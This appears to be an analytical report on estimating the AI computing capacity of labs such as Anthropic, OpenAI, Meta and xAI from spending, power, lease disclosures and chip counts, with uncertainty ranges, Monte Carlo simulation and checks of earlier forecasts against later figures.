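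For 2025, SpaceX disclosed only that its "infrastructure and cloud computing" expenses had risen by about $1.85 billion. Adding that to the entire research budget for 2024 gives $3.0 billion, which Epoch AI describes as a fairly strict upper bound. That is enough to rent about 171,000 H100e for a year at $2 an hour each. The cooling at the two Colossus sites could have supported about 680,000 H100e at the end of 2025, so the upper bound for the whole lab is around 850,000, a third above the best guess of 635,000.

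That ceiling may be too low. Converting a spending limit into a limit on chips requires using the lowest plausible rental price. At $1.30 an hour, $3.0 billion would rent 263,000 H100e for a year, raising the ceiling to about 940,000. The spending limit also applies to the year as a whole, so if xAI rented much more in December than in January, the year-end rate could have been higher.

Disclosures about customers work in a similar way. American companies must report any customer that provides 10% or more of their revenue. CoreWeave's revenue was about $2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and it reported two such customers, at 45% and 20%. Epoch AI is almost certain that these were Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, Meta provided less than 10% of the revenue and paid at most $200 million that quarter. That is $800 million a year, about a third of the average annual value of its $14.2 billion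 contract with CoreWeave. At $1.34 an hour, the central price that Epoch AI assumes for Meta's large 2025 contracts, $200 million would pay for an average of 68,000 H100e over the quarter. If Meta was instead the 20% customer, this limit is wrong, because Meta was paying $1.6 billion a year.

This limit is useful because Meta's announced deals suggest a very different amount of compute. Its 2025 agreements with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius total $7–8 billion a year if the Oracle deal lasts six years, enough to rent 600,000 to 680,000 H100e at the same price. Epoch AI's median estimate of the rented capacity Meta had running at the end of 2025 is 91,000 H100e, with a 25% chance that it had none.

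Some disclosures are too vague to set a limit on spending. Nvidia wrote in its annual report that cloud purchases by one "AI research and deployment company" accounted for "a meaningful amount" of its revenue. The unnamed company is almost certainly OpenAI, but Nvidia didn't say whether "meaningful" meant more than 10%.

### What an hour of compute costs

The formula worked for OpenAI in 2025 partly because prices were fairly well known. In 2026, they were not. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with CPUs, memory and other components, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). If the GPUs are Blackwells, as Epoch AI presumes, the price is:

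$920 million × 12 ÷ (110,000 × 2.53 × 8,760) = $4.53 per H100e-hour

That is 3.4 times the $1.34 assumed for large contracts a year earlier. Anthropic's May leases from SpaceX cost $1.25 billion a month. If the leases cover the 516,000 H100e calculated earlier, Anthropic pays about $3.32 per H100e-hour.

| Contract or survey | Price per H100e-hour |
|---|---|
| One-year H100 rentals, 2023 | about $3.00 |
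| One-year H100 rentals, 2024 | low $2s |
| Survey of long contracts, August 2025 | $1.30–1.60 |
| Anthropic's leases from SpaceX, May 2026 | about $3.30 |
| Google's lease from SpaceX, June 2026 | about $4.50 |

Anyone who extended the 2023–2025 price trend to 2026 would have assumed a price of perhaps $1 and overestimated how much compute Google was renting by a factor of more than four.

The 2026 leases may not be typical either. They are for large blocks of chips that SpaceX could deliver within months, when most suppliers needed far longer. They may also be easier to leave than an ordinary long contract, and that flexibility normally raises the price. Either side can end Anthropic's agreements with 90 days' notice. *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that Google could terminate its deal if SpaceX failed to provide the chips by 30 September.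 *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors, 2026) argues that the contract's terms commit Google to less than the $30 billion in the headlines.

The price in the formula should be the average across all of a lab's contracts, old and new. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that its compute bill for 2026 would be $50 billion, about three times that of 2025. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that OpenAI's compute will more than triple, provided newer chips deliver more compute per dollar. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, $50 billion would pay for an average of 4.3 million H100e over the year. At Google's price it would pay for 1.3 million, less than OpenAI already had when the year began. OpenAI's older contracts make the lower figure very unlikely, but the more of its 2026 capacity it rented at new prices, the less safe it is to assume that compute grew as fast as spending.

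Rental prices are also wrong for companies that own their chips. Epoch AI thinks that Google's TPUs cost it less than $1 per H100e-hour, because Google pays neither Nvidia's prices nor a cloud company's profit margin. Alphabet reported $16.8 billion in costs for "Alphabet-level activities" in 2025, mostly for shared AI research. If AI research was costing $15–20 billion a year by the end of 2025, and half of that went to compute, DeepMind would have had roughly 0.9 to 1.1 million H100e for research at $1 per H100e-hour, and more at a lower price. Epoch AI doesn't use this calculation in its model because Alphabet hasn't disclosed the compute share and Epoch AI suspects that half is too high.

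### Anthropic's second quarter of 2026

Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Its prospectus gives a compute cost of $5.6 billion for the second quarter, or $22.4 billion a year, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The table shows how many H100e Anthropic could rent for that amount.

| Price per H100e-hour | Average over the quarter (H100e) |
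|---|---|
| $1.34 (large 2025 contracts) | 1.9 million |
| $2.00 | 1.3 million |
| $3.32 (Anthropic's leases from SpaceX) | 0.8 million |
| $4.53 (Google's lease from SpaceX) | 0.6 million |

Other evidence rules out the bottom row. In April Anthropic said it was using over a million Trainium2 chips, which alone equal about 660,000 H100e. If the $5.6 billion covers all of those chips, its average price was at most about $3.90.

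Using one price for the SpaceX capacity and another for everything else narrows the range further. The SpaceX leases began in May, so they cost at most $2.5 billion in the second quarter, and probably less because the capacity was still ramping up. If they cost the full $2.5 billion, Anthropic would have had an average of 344,000 H100e from SpaceX and $3.1 billion left for its other suppliers. That would rent another 1.06 million at $1.34, for a total of 1.4 million. A smaller SpaceX bill would bring the total closer to 1.9 million. If the other suppliers charged $2.00 instead, the range would be 1.05 to 1.3 million. The biggest unknown is the prices in Anthropic's older contracts, which were mostly with Amazon and Google.

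These are averages for a quarter in which Anthropic was growing fast. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the cost for the first half of the year, which leaves about $3.3 billion for the first quarter. Applying the growth formula to the two quarters puts the spending rate at the end of June 28% above the second-quarter average. Compute probably grew by less than that, because some of the extra spending went on the expensive SpaceX leases.

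The label "compute and infrastructure" is broader than chip rental and could include storage, networking between sites or the cost of staff who run the systems. If such items made up 20% of the total, every figure in the table would be 25% too high. How much of the expense goes into the formula should depend on how the prospectus defines it. The $5.6 billion seems to cover both research and serving customers. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the first-half cost went to serving customers, so an estimate based only on that part would miss most of the fleet.

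Anthropic's compute bill also probably includes a kind of capacity that OpenAI's 2025 bill left out. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic pays for the compute that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve Claude to their own customers.

Capital spending would be a much worse guide to Anthropic's compute. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Even if Anthropic had spent all of that on H100s at $28,000 each, it would have bought only about 17,000.

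### Commitments are not capacity

The largest numbers in Anthropic's filings concern compute that it will use later, if at all.

| Figure | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost | $5.6 billion | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Payments due | $70.7 billion | 12 months after 30 September 2026 |
| Leases signed but not started by 30 June 2026 | $321.4 billion | Future years |
| All purchase and lease obligations | $900.9 billion | To 2045 |

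Only the first row describes capacity that Anthropic was already paying to use. The leases in the third row had not started, so they add nothing to a count for mid-2026, even if the contracts are firm.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes the $900.9 billion from an amendment of 10 November. At $1.34 per H100e per hour, that would buy 77 million H100e for one year, more than twice all the AI compute running in the world in December 2026. Spread evenly to 2045, it is about $47 billion a year, and Anthropic expects to incur only half the total by the end of 2030. Totals also depend on which contracts they include. Forlini's $542–567 billion, from the October version of the prospectus, consists of $417 billion for deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and $125–150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.

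The $70.7 billion commitment is the most useful because it covers a short period. It is just over three times the annual rate for the second quarter. Dividing it by the same range of prices gives an average of 1.8 to 6.0 million H100e for the year to September 2027, but the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Anthropic can rent more than it has committed to. It may also receive less than it pays for, because suppliers can deliver late, and EconoTimes notes that some agreements may require payment for unused capacity. Some of the money may be for equipment that lasts for years, in which case an hourly rental price is the wrong divisor.

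New contracts can quickly make a fleet estimate out of date, as Anthropic's deals with SpaceX show. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of compute from SpaceX through 2029, according to Forlini. At $1.25 billion a month, the May leases would cost at most $55 billion over that period, so more than half of the total must come from later deals or expansions. The 516,000 H100e calculated earlier does not include these additions.

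## Combining the evidence into one range: Anthropic at the end of 2025

Estimating Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 requires nearly all the methods described so far. Anthropic rented almost all of its chips, its suppliers used three main kinds, and the most cited figure for its total came from a competitor.

The estimate covers the peak computing capacity, in H100e, that Anthropic had running on 31 December 2025 for research, training and serving users, regardless of who owned the chips. It includes the chips that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve Claude to their own customers, because Anthropic pays for those chips and books all the revenue.

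Epoch AI estimates the size of that part from a report that Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million of this revenue in 2025. The partners reportedly receive about half of the gross margin. If the margin was 40–80%, they received 20–40% of the revenue, so the sales were $0.9–1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses roughly $1 billion, or 20–25% of what Anthropic earned from people using its models. Since most of Anthropic's compute spending went to research and training, the chips behind these sales made up only about 10% of its compute. In May 2026 Epoch AI had estimated that counting them would add roughly 25% to the total, so an estimate is ambiguous by 0.1 to 0.3 million H100e if it is unclear whether they are included.

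### The floor: Project Rainier

Project Rainier is Amazon's program to supply Anthropic with data centers full of Trainium chips. Its main campus is the New Carlisle site in Indiana, one of the record holders discussed above. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e. Amazon also had a site in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e.

| Evidence accepted | Floor (H100e) | Assumptions |
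|---|---|---|
| Indiana, low end | 360,000 | Anthropic used the whole campus, and Epoch AI's estimate is at most 1.3 times too high |
| Indiana, central estimate | 470,000 | Anthropic used the whole campus, and the estimate is right |
| Indiana and Mississippi | 670,000 | Anthropic used both sites alone, and both estimates are right |

The Indiana figure is fairly firm, because many reports describe the campus as built for Anthropic and Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic was its only or main user. For Mississippi, Epoch AI cites at least one industry analyst who assigns the site to Anthropic, and considers exclusive use likely but less obvious. This evidence is strong enough to include Mississippi in the best guess but not in the lower bound.

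Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that it was using over one million Trainium2 chips doesn't show whether any of them were in Mississippi. By the end of March the Indiana campus had grown to about 690,000 H100e, or about 1.05 million Trainium2 chips, so Indiana alone could account for them. The statement also doesn't give a lower bound for December, because the campus grew so much in between.

### A rival's 1.4 GW

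OpenAI had reason to understate Anthropic's capacity in its memo to investors, so the 1.4 GW may be too low. It could also be too high if OpenAI made a mistake, such as counting capacity that suppliers had not yet switched on or quoting facility power.

Epoch AI's range is 1.0 to 1.9 GW of IT power, with a median of 1.38 GW. Both ends differ from the median by the same factor, so the range does not correct for OpenAI's motives. The low end mostly accounts for the possibility that OpenAI meant facility power, since 1.4 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.4 is 1.0 GW of IT power. At the high end, Anthropic would have as much compute as OpenAI, but Epoch AI considers it almost certain that OpenAI had significantly more, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money.

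22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, added up Anthropic's deals and got 2 GW for the beginning of 2026, but noted that the timing could be imprecise. Adding up deals tends to overstate running capacity, because the total can include capacity that is only contracted. The 2 GW figure justifies keeping some probability on high values, but not raising the central estimate.

### Converting a mixed fleet

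Converting power to compute requires knowing the share of power that went to Trainium2 chips, because they deliver less compute per megawatt than the rest of the fleet. Epoch AI uses 754 H100e per megawatt for Trainium2. For Nvidia's chips it uses the mix from its OpenAI model, which gives 945, and for Google's TPUs it uses 1,009. Because the last two figures are close, Epoch AI treats everything except Trainium as one group, at the midpoint of 977.

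The Indiana campus alone had over 600 MW of IT power, so Trainium2 plausibly accounted for more than half of Anthropic's capacity. With Epoch AI's median share of 52%:

1,377 MW × (0.52 × 754 + 0.48 × 977) ≈ 1.19 million H100e

Epoch AI's 90% interval is 0.84 to 1.72 million.

Epoch AI checked Trainium2's share of Anthropic's power against Amazon's count of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, which would draw about 1.2 GW. If half of Anthropic's 1.4 GW was Trainium2, Anthropic was using 58% of those chips, which is plausible for by far the largest outside customer. The two Amazon sites would together hold about a million Trainium2 chips and draw roughly 890 MW, or 64% of 1.4 GW, which suggests a higher share. Using 64% instead of 52% lowers the estimate by only 3%.

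Other statements are consistent with a fleet of this kind. In early April Anthropic (2026) called Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner, and said it also used TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. The same announcement covers several gigawatts of new TPU capacity, which doesn't count here because it starts in 2027. Forlini adds AMD GPUs to the list, based on the October prospectus. Epoch AI's model for 2025 includes none, but they were probably a small part of the fleet then, if Anthropic used them at all.

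### The cross-check from spending

The Information reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. If spending grew by a constant percentage, the formula from the previous section gives a rate of about $10.8 billion a year at the end of 2025. At $1.95 per H100e-hour, Epoch AI's central price for Anthropic in 2024, that would rent 0.63 million H100e. At $1.34, the central price for Meta's large contracts of 2025, it would rent 0.92 million. (Epoch AI did not make this calculation, as it used Anthropic's spending only to estimate 2024.)

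Both results are well below 1.19 million. However, Anthropic's prospectus has since provided better spending figures. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) cites a Reuters report that compute and infrastructure cost $7.33 billion in 2025, three times as much as in 2024. EconoTimes gives the cost for the first half of 2025, and Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, gives it for the first nine months. Subtracting the shorter totals from the longer ones gives the costs for the third and fourth quarters.

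| Period | Cost | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $2.05 billion | $8.2 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $2.95 billion | $11.8 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $3.35 billion | $13.4 billion |

If costs rose steadily over the winter, the annualized rate on 31 December was between $11.8 billion and $13.4 billion. At the middle of that range, $12.6 billion a year, Anthropic could rent 0.74 million H100e at $1.95 per hour each, or 1.07 million at $1.34.

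The calculation can also run backward, from a number of chips to the price Anthropic must have paid.

| Anthropic's compute (H100e) | Implied price per H100e-hour |
|---|---|
| 0.84 million (low end of Epoch AI's interval) | $1.71 |
| 1.19 million (median) | $1.21 |
| 1.72 million (high end) | $0.84 |

A price of $1.21 is a little below the $1.30 to $1.60 that customers were paying for Nvidia chips on long contracts in August 2025, which seems reasonable for a fleet that was half Trainium. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, says the company's chips cost customers significantly less, although he has a commercial interest in saying so. A price of $0.84 is much harder to believe, because Google's own cost for its TPUs was probably not far below $1 and suppliers normally add a profit. Some of the bill also went on infrastructure other than chips, so the true price per chip is even lower in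 every row. The spending evidence is therefore a reason to doubt the top of Epoch AI's interval.

The quarterly figures also help explain a discrepancy that Epoch AI noticed. Anthropic's reported bill for 2025 was about 42% of OpenAI's, but the memo put its power at 74% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggested that Anthropic's growth may have come late in the year, and it did, with 40% of the annual cost falling in the last quarter. By the end of December, Anthropic was spending at about 52% of OpenAI's estimated rate. The rest of the gap would be explained if Anthropic paid about a quarter less than OpenAI per H100e-hour, which its cheaper chips could account for.

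### The estimate for 2024

Nobody has published Anthropic's power capacity for the end of 2024, so Epoch AI relied on spending alone. Steady growth between the two annual totals would put the spending rate at $4.0 billion a year. Epoch AI assumed that growth was somewhat faster later in 2025, which lowers the rate to $3.6 billion. Dividing by $1.95 per H100e-hour gives 209,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 145,000 to 298,000.

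The prospectus supports the spending rate. If costs grew steadily from 2024 into the first half of 2025, the rate at the start of 2025 was about $3.7 billion a year. Over longer periods the growth was uneven. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023, so its spending rose more than fivefold in 2024 and then threefold in 2025.

Anthropic's compute appears to have grown 5.7-fold in 2025 (1.19 million divided by 209,000). This growth rate is unreliable because the two estimates come from different methods. If the 2024 estimate is 20% below the truth and the 2025 estimate 20% above it, the real growth was 3.8-fold.

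### The ceiling

Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2 chips equal 0.92 million H100e, so Anthropic can't have had more than that in Trainium2. Its other chips came mainly from Google and from Amazon's stock of Nvidia GPUs. By the central estimates above, Google's cloud business had about 1.1 million H100e running that DeepMind wasn't using. Amazon's 9% share of Nvidia's sales comes to about 0.9 million H100e if three quarters of the chips were running. If Anthropic had used all three, it would have had 2.9 million H100e, and Amazon and Google would have had no accelerators left for other customers.

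A more plausible limit for Anthropic is about 1.7 million, which includes every Trainium2, half of the Google capacity and a quarter of Amazon's Nvidia chips, though both fractions are guesses.

Spending gives an upper limit that depends on fewer guesses. If costs were rising, the annualized rate on 31 December was no higher than the following quarter's $13.4 billion. If Anthropic also paid at least $0.80 per H100e-hour on average, it had at most 1.9 million H100e.

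### Combining bounds

The total must satisfy every strict bound, so the range runs from the highest lower bound to the lowest upper bound. For Anthropic, that is 360,000 to 1.9 million.

If the highest lower bound exceeds the lowest upper bound, no value satisfies both, and at least one assumption is false. This nearly happened with Trainium2. Epoch AI had initially inferred 2.5 million chips from Amazon's data centers, while Amazon's own figure was 1.4 million. An analyst who treated the first as a lower bound and the second as an upper bound would have been left with no possible value. Averaging the two would have given 1.95 million chips, almost 40% too many. The right response is to look for the false assumption, which here was about what the data centers contained.

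Taking the overlap of 90% intervals is not a valid way to combine them. Epoch AI's interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million and the spending range of 0.74 to 1.07 million overlap between 0.84 and 1.07 million. That overlap may not have a 90% chance of containing the true value, and an overlap can become very narrow precisely when the two estimates disagree.

### Simulating the uncertain inputs

Epoch AI gets its interval from a Monte Carlo simulation, which works as follows:

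1. Give each uncertain input a probability distribution.
2. Draw one random value for each input.
3. Calculate the total from those values.
4. Repeat thousands of times and sort the results.

The middle result is the median, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. One draw might be 1,200 MW of power, a Trainium share of 60%, Trainium chips 5% less efficient than assumed and other chips 10% more efficient:

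1,200 × (0.6 × 754 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 977 × 1.10) ≈ 1.03 million H100e

A simulation avoids the exaggerated range that comes from setting every input to its worst value at once. If all four of Epoch AI's inputs were at the unfavorable ends of their ranges, Anthropic would have had about 0.68 million H100e, below the simulated low end of 0.84 million.

An estimator can see which input matters most by varying each one across its 90% range while holding the others at their central values.

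| Input | 90% range | Anthropic's compute (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Total IT power | 992–1,889 MW | 0.86–1.63 million |
| Efficiency of the other chips | 0.80 to 1.26 times the central value | 1.06–1.36 million |
| Efficiency of Trainium2 | 0.85 to 1.21 times the central value | 1.11–1.30 million |
| Trainium2's share of the power | 35–70% | 1.24–1.14 million |

Power accounts for about four fifths of the variance. If Anthropic disclosed that its IT power was exactly 1.38 GW, the interval would shrink to roughly 1.0 to 1.4 million. Learning the exact Trainium share would hardly change it. Epoch AI tested a more extreme change, raising that share from 20% to 80%, and the median fell by only 15%, from 1.30 to 1.11 million. More research on Anthropic's chip mix is therefore a poor use of time unless it also reveals the total power.

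The simulation has a flaw that this table doesn't show. Epoch AI draws total power and the Trainium share independently, so some draws combine low power with a low share. At 1.0 GW and a 35% share, Anthropic would have had only 264,000 H100e in Trainium chips, much less than the 470,000 that Epoch AI estimates for the Indiana campus. By a rough calculation, about a third of the draws have less Trainium compute than that estimate, and a tenth have less than the cautious estimate of 360,000.

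Discarding every draw below 470,000 would raise the median to about 1.25 million and the low end to around 0.9 million. That overcorrects slightly, because the campus estimate is uncertain. A better model would draw the capacity of the Amazon sites and of everything else separately, then add them. The Trainium share would then be high whenever the total was low.

### Copied figures and shared errors

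At least five publications, including two by Epoch AI, give the 1.4 GW figure, and all of them seem to have taken it from the same memo. Blockport's *OpenAI says 1.9 GW compute; Anthropic cites deals, $30B* says Anthropic "reported" the figure, which would make it Anthropic's own disclosure. Epoch AI attributes it to OpenAI, and the Blockport article supports that attribution, since it describes a document for OpenAI's investors that also forecasts Anthropic's capacity for 2027.

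Treating copies as separate sources makes an estimate look far more certain than it is. Epoch AI allows for the memo's figure to be wrong by a factor of 1.38 in either direction. If five analysts had independently made estimates that good, their average would probably be within 15% of the truth, but five copies of one estimate are no more accurate than the original. Before counting a source, an estimator should trace its figure to whoever first measured or guessed it.

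Separate estimates can also share an error even when neither is based on the other. Epoch AI's models for OpenAI and Anthropic use the same Nvidia chip mix and the same allowance for equipment outside the servers, and both start from gigawatt figures that OpenAI supplied. If OpenAI quoted facility power for itself, it may well have done the same for Anthropic.

The table shows how this affects the two labs' combined compute and the difference between them. It treats the 90% intervals as roughly symmetrical, at 1.74 ± 0.47 million for OpenAI and 1.19 ± 0.44 million for Anthropic.

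| Correlation between the errors | Combined total (H100e) | OpenAI's lead (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.93 ± 0.64 million | 0.55 ± 0.64 million |
| 0.5 | 2.93 ± 0.79 million | 0.55 ± 0.46 million |
| 1 | 2.93 ± 0.91 million | 0.55 ± 0.03 million |

Errors shared by the two labs' estimates widen the range for their combined compute but cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. The interval for OpenAI's lead includes zero if the errors are independent, but not if they have a correlation of 0.5. An analyst can therefore be more certain about which lab has more compute than about how much they have together.

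Epoch AI assumes a correlation of 0.5 between Anthropic's spending in 2024 and 2025, since The Information reported both figures and may have used the same definition of compute spending for each. If both figures are 20% too high, the estimated spending rate is 20% too high, but the percentage growth between the years is unaffected. Epoch AI also assumes a correlation of 0.5 between DeepMind's shares of Google's cloud and internal compute, which widens its interval for DeepMind. Both correlations are judgments, so such a model is worth rerunning with values of 0 and 1 to see how much the estimate changes.

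### Merging the power and spending estimates

The last step is to combine the power and spending estimates. For the spending estimate, suppose there is a 90% chance that Anthropic paid between $1.00 and $1.95 per H100e-hour. At $12.6 billion a year, this gives 0.74 to 1.44 million H100e, with a central value of about 1.03 million. At the fleet efficiency in Epoch AI's model, that range corresponds to 0.85 to 1.66 GW, which is consistent with the memo's 1.4 GW but doesn't confirm it.

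The two estimates are about equally uncertain, so they should get equal weight. Their geometric mean, which suits errors expressed as ratios, is 1.1 million H100e. If their errors were independent, the 90% interval would be about 0.86 to 1.41 million.

The two estimates may not be independent. OpenAI's method is unknown, and it could have worked out Anthropic's capacity partly from press reports about Anthropic's spending. In that case, much of the agreement between the estimates would come from shared evidence. A somewhat wider range of 0.8 to 1.5 million H100e allows for this. Its upper bound is still below Epoch AI's 1.72 million, which would require an implausibly low price.

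### Reporting the result

Readers given only a single number, such as "1.1 million", may compare it with figures for other dates or definitions. A usable estimate includes the quantity, the date, the bounds, the interval and the assumptions.

| Item | Entry for Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Running capacity available to Anthropic, almost all rented, including chips that serve Claude through cloud partners |
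| Date | 31 December 2025 |
| Unit | H100e at peak 8-bit speed |
| Best guess | 1.1 million |
| 90% interval | 0.8–1.5 million |
| Lower bound | 360,000, if Anthropic used the whole Indiana campus and Epoch AI's estimate of it is at most 1.3 times too high |
| Upper bound | 1.9 million, if costs were rising and Anthropic paid at least $0.80 per H100e-hour |
| Main assumptions | OpenAI's 1.4 GW is roughly right and means IT power; Anthropic's average price was $1.00–1.95 per H100e-hour |
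| Evidence that would change it most | Anthropic's IT power at the end of 2025, or its average rental price |

The bounds and the interval belong in separate rows because the same error can affect them differently. If Amazon turned out to have rented half of the Indiana campus to someone else, the lower bound would be wrong, but the best guess might barely change. Rounding also matters, because writing 1,107,000 would suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

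The estimate also needs to state the date and version of each source. The spending figures changed between the press reports and the prospectus, and the prospectus kept changing. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 17 November, just over three weeks after the first public version. A reader who knows which version an estimate used can replace a single input and recalculate the total.

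## Checking estimates against later evidence

To score an estimate, a critic needs a record of its date, unit and definition. Without these details, the critic can often make the estimate look good or bad by choosing which later figure to compare it with.

When better evidence appears, the simplest way to score an estimate is to divide it by the later figure. Ratios of 2 and 0.5 are equally large errors in opposite directions, so it is better to average errors as factors than as percentages. If the estimates are ranges, about nine in ten 90% intervals should contain the true value. A single miss therefore proves little, but an analyst with no misses in 30 intervals has probably set them too wide.

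A later figure isn't always better evidence. Epoch AI gave a median of 615,000 H100e for SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, and its later median was 635,000. Both figures come from versions of the same model, so neither can be used to check the other.

### Three published estimates

In October 2024, Epoch AI estimated how much AI compute four companies owned in mid-2024. It started with Nvidia's data center revenue since early 2022, about $111 billion, and subtracted 15–20% for networking. It then treated every chip sold in 2022 as an A100 and every later one as an H100 costing $20,000 to $40,000. This gave about 3 million H100e, which it divided among customers by their estimated shares of Nvidia's revenue. For Google, it added TPUs, based on reports from two research firms. Voronoi lists the totals as 1.24 million for Google, 660,000 for Microsoft, 400,000 for Meta and 290,000 for Amazon.

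*Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players*, posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2024, covers those four companies and xAI. Its author started from Meta's target of 600,000 H100e for the end of 2024 and put Microsoft 25–50% higher, because Microsoft bought more from Nvidia. The author estimated Google's total at 1.0 to 1.5 million H100e from its spending on servers. For 2025, the author took reported orders for Blackwell chips, subtracted 15% to avoid counting 2024 deliveries twice, and counted each chip as 2.2 H100s.

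In the AI 2027 compute forecast, published in April 2025, Dean estimated the world's stock of AI compute from the production capacity for chips, memory and packaging, then split the growth among owners according to their spending on AI servers. For 2025, Dean guessed the share of each company's announced budget that would go to servers and divided that amount by $20,000 to $23,000 per H100 equivalent. The figure for OpenAI came from reports of its costs.

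The table compares the three estimates with later figures, in millions of H100e. Each company's figure for the end of 2025 is its earlier stock plus the purchases the author projected. For the LessWrong post, Amazon's earlier stock is Meta's scaled by the ratio of their shares of Nvidia's revenue.

| Compute counted | Epoch AI, 2024 | LessWrong post | Dean | Later figure | Main basis of the later figure |
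|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, mid-2024 | 2.6 | – | – | about 2.2, including Oracle | Chip sales model |
| Microsoft, end of 2024 | – | 0.75–0.9 | 1.1 | about 1.0 | Share of Nvidia's sales |
| Meta, end of 2024 | – | 0.6 | 1.1 | about 0.5, Nvidia chips only | Share of Nvidia's sales |
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | – | – | 0.46 | 0.38 | OpenAI's disclosed power |
| Anthropic, end of 2024 | – | – | 0.36 | 0.21 | Reported spending |
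| World, end of 2024 | – | – | 8.5 | 6.7 | Chip sales model |
| Microsoft, end of 2025 | – | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | Share of Nvidia's sales |
| Google, end of 2025 | – | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | Chip sales model |
| Amazon, end of 2025 | – | 1.2 | at least 2.9 | 2.1–2.5 | Chip sales model |
| Meta, end of 2025 | – | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.3 | Share of Nvidia's sales |
| xAI, end of 2025 | – | 0.5–1.0 | 1.5 | 0.55 | SpaceX's filing |
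| World, end of 2025 | – | – | 18 | 20 | Chip sales model |

Some of the later figures are themselves rough. The 6.7 million for the end of 2024 is the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 divided by three, the growth factor Epoch AI gives for 2025. *The State of AI Compute* (Cuofano, 2026) puts the world's tracked compute at about 2.5 million H100e in the first quarter of 2024, and steady growth from there to 6.7 million gives 3.5 million by the middle of the year. The five largest owners had 63% of the total in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, and probably about the same share a few months later. The figures for Microsoft and Meta at the end of 2024 come from multiplying the roughly 4.5 million H100e that Nvidia sold outside China in 2023 and 2024 by Epoch AI's later revenue shares for the two companies, 21% and 11%.

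Even a later published estimate can be out of date. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Amazon about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, roughly half of them from Amazon's own chips. Using Amazon's own count of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips lowers the total to about 2.1 million.

Dean's totals were more accurate than the figures for individual companies. Dean's figures for the five companies at the end of 2025 add up to 14.6 million H100e, within 10% of the later sum, although xAI's was 2.7 times too high. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, also found compute growth "mostly on pace", except perhaps for the largest training run. The LessWrong post's five figures add up to about a quarter less than the later sum.

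### Where the errors came from

Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow 2.1-fold in 2025, but it grew about threefold. Dean's estimate of the starting stock was 27% too high, which partly offset this error, so the forecast for the end of the year was only 10% too low. Part of the 27% excess may be due to Epoch AI's totals, used here for comparison, which include Google's TPUs only from 2023 and so leave out older ones that Dean may have counted.

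Errors in assumed chip prices affected the estimates for Google most. The LessWrong author assumed that a dollar spent on TPUs bought as much compute as a dollar spent on GPUs, and said this might be conservative. Dean put Google's cost per H100e in 2024 at $22,000 and Microsoft's at $39,000, but expected the gap to nearly close in 2025, at $20,000 and $23,000. Epoch AI later estimated that a TPUv7 cost Google about $5,200 per H100e, while a Blackwell cost its buyers about $14,600. Those prices are for the chip alone, and including servers and networking narrows the gap, but both authors still underestimated Google's compute.

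The LessWrong post's estimate of Nvidia's 2024 output had a smaller price error. Dividing revenue by $25,000 per H100e gave 4 million H100e. Epoch AI's later sales model gives about 3.6 million, which implies a price closer to $30,000.

How accurate an estimate looks can depend on whether it is compared with chips sold or chips running. Dean's estimate of 18 million for the end of 2025 is 10% below the 20 million sold, but 12% above the 16 million that were running if installation took one quarter. Dean started from production, so the estimate should be compared with sales. Similarly, the LessWrong post's estimate of 3.5 million for Google almost matches the 3.4 million chips that Google had running, but that figure is a sum of purchases and should be compared with the 5.0 million that Google owned.

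The accuracy of Dean's next forecast, 40 million H100e for the end of 2026, will also depend on whether it counts chips sold or chips running. Makers had probably sold that many by the end of September, but only about 34 million were running in early December.

Dean probably counted some of Anthropic's chips before they were running. He estimated that the lab had 360,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and attributed much of that to a new Amazon cluster of 400,000 Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI estimates that only about 300,000 Trainium2 chips had been delivered in total by then. Dean's figure also looks too high given Anthropic's spending. Epoch AI puts the lab's spending rate at $3.6 billion a year, which would cover 360,000 H100e only at $1.14 an hour each, when H100s were renting for a little over $2.

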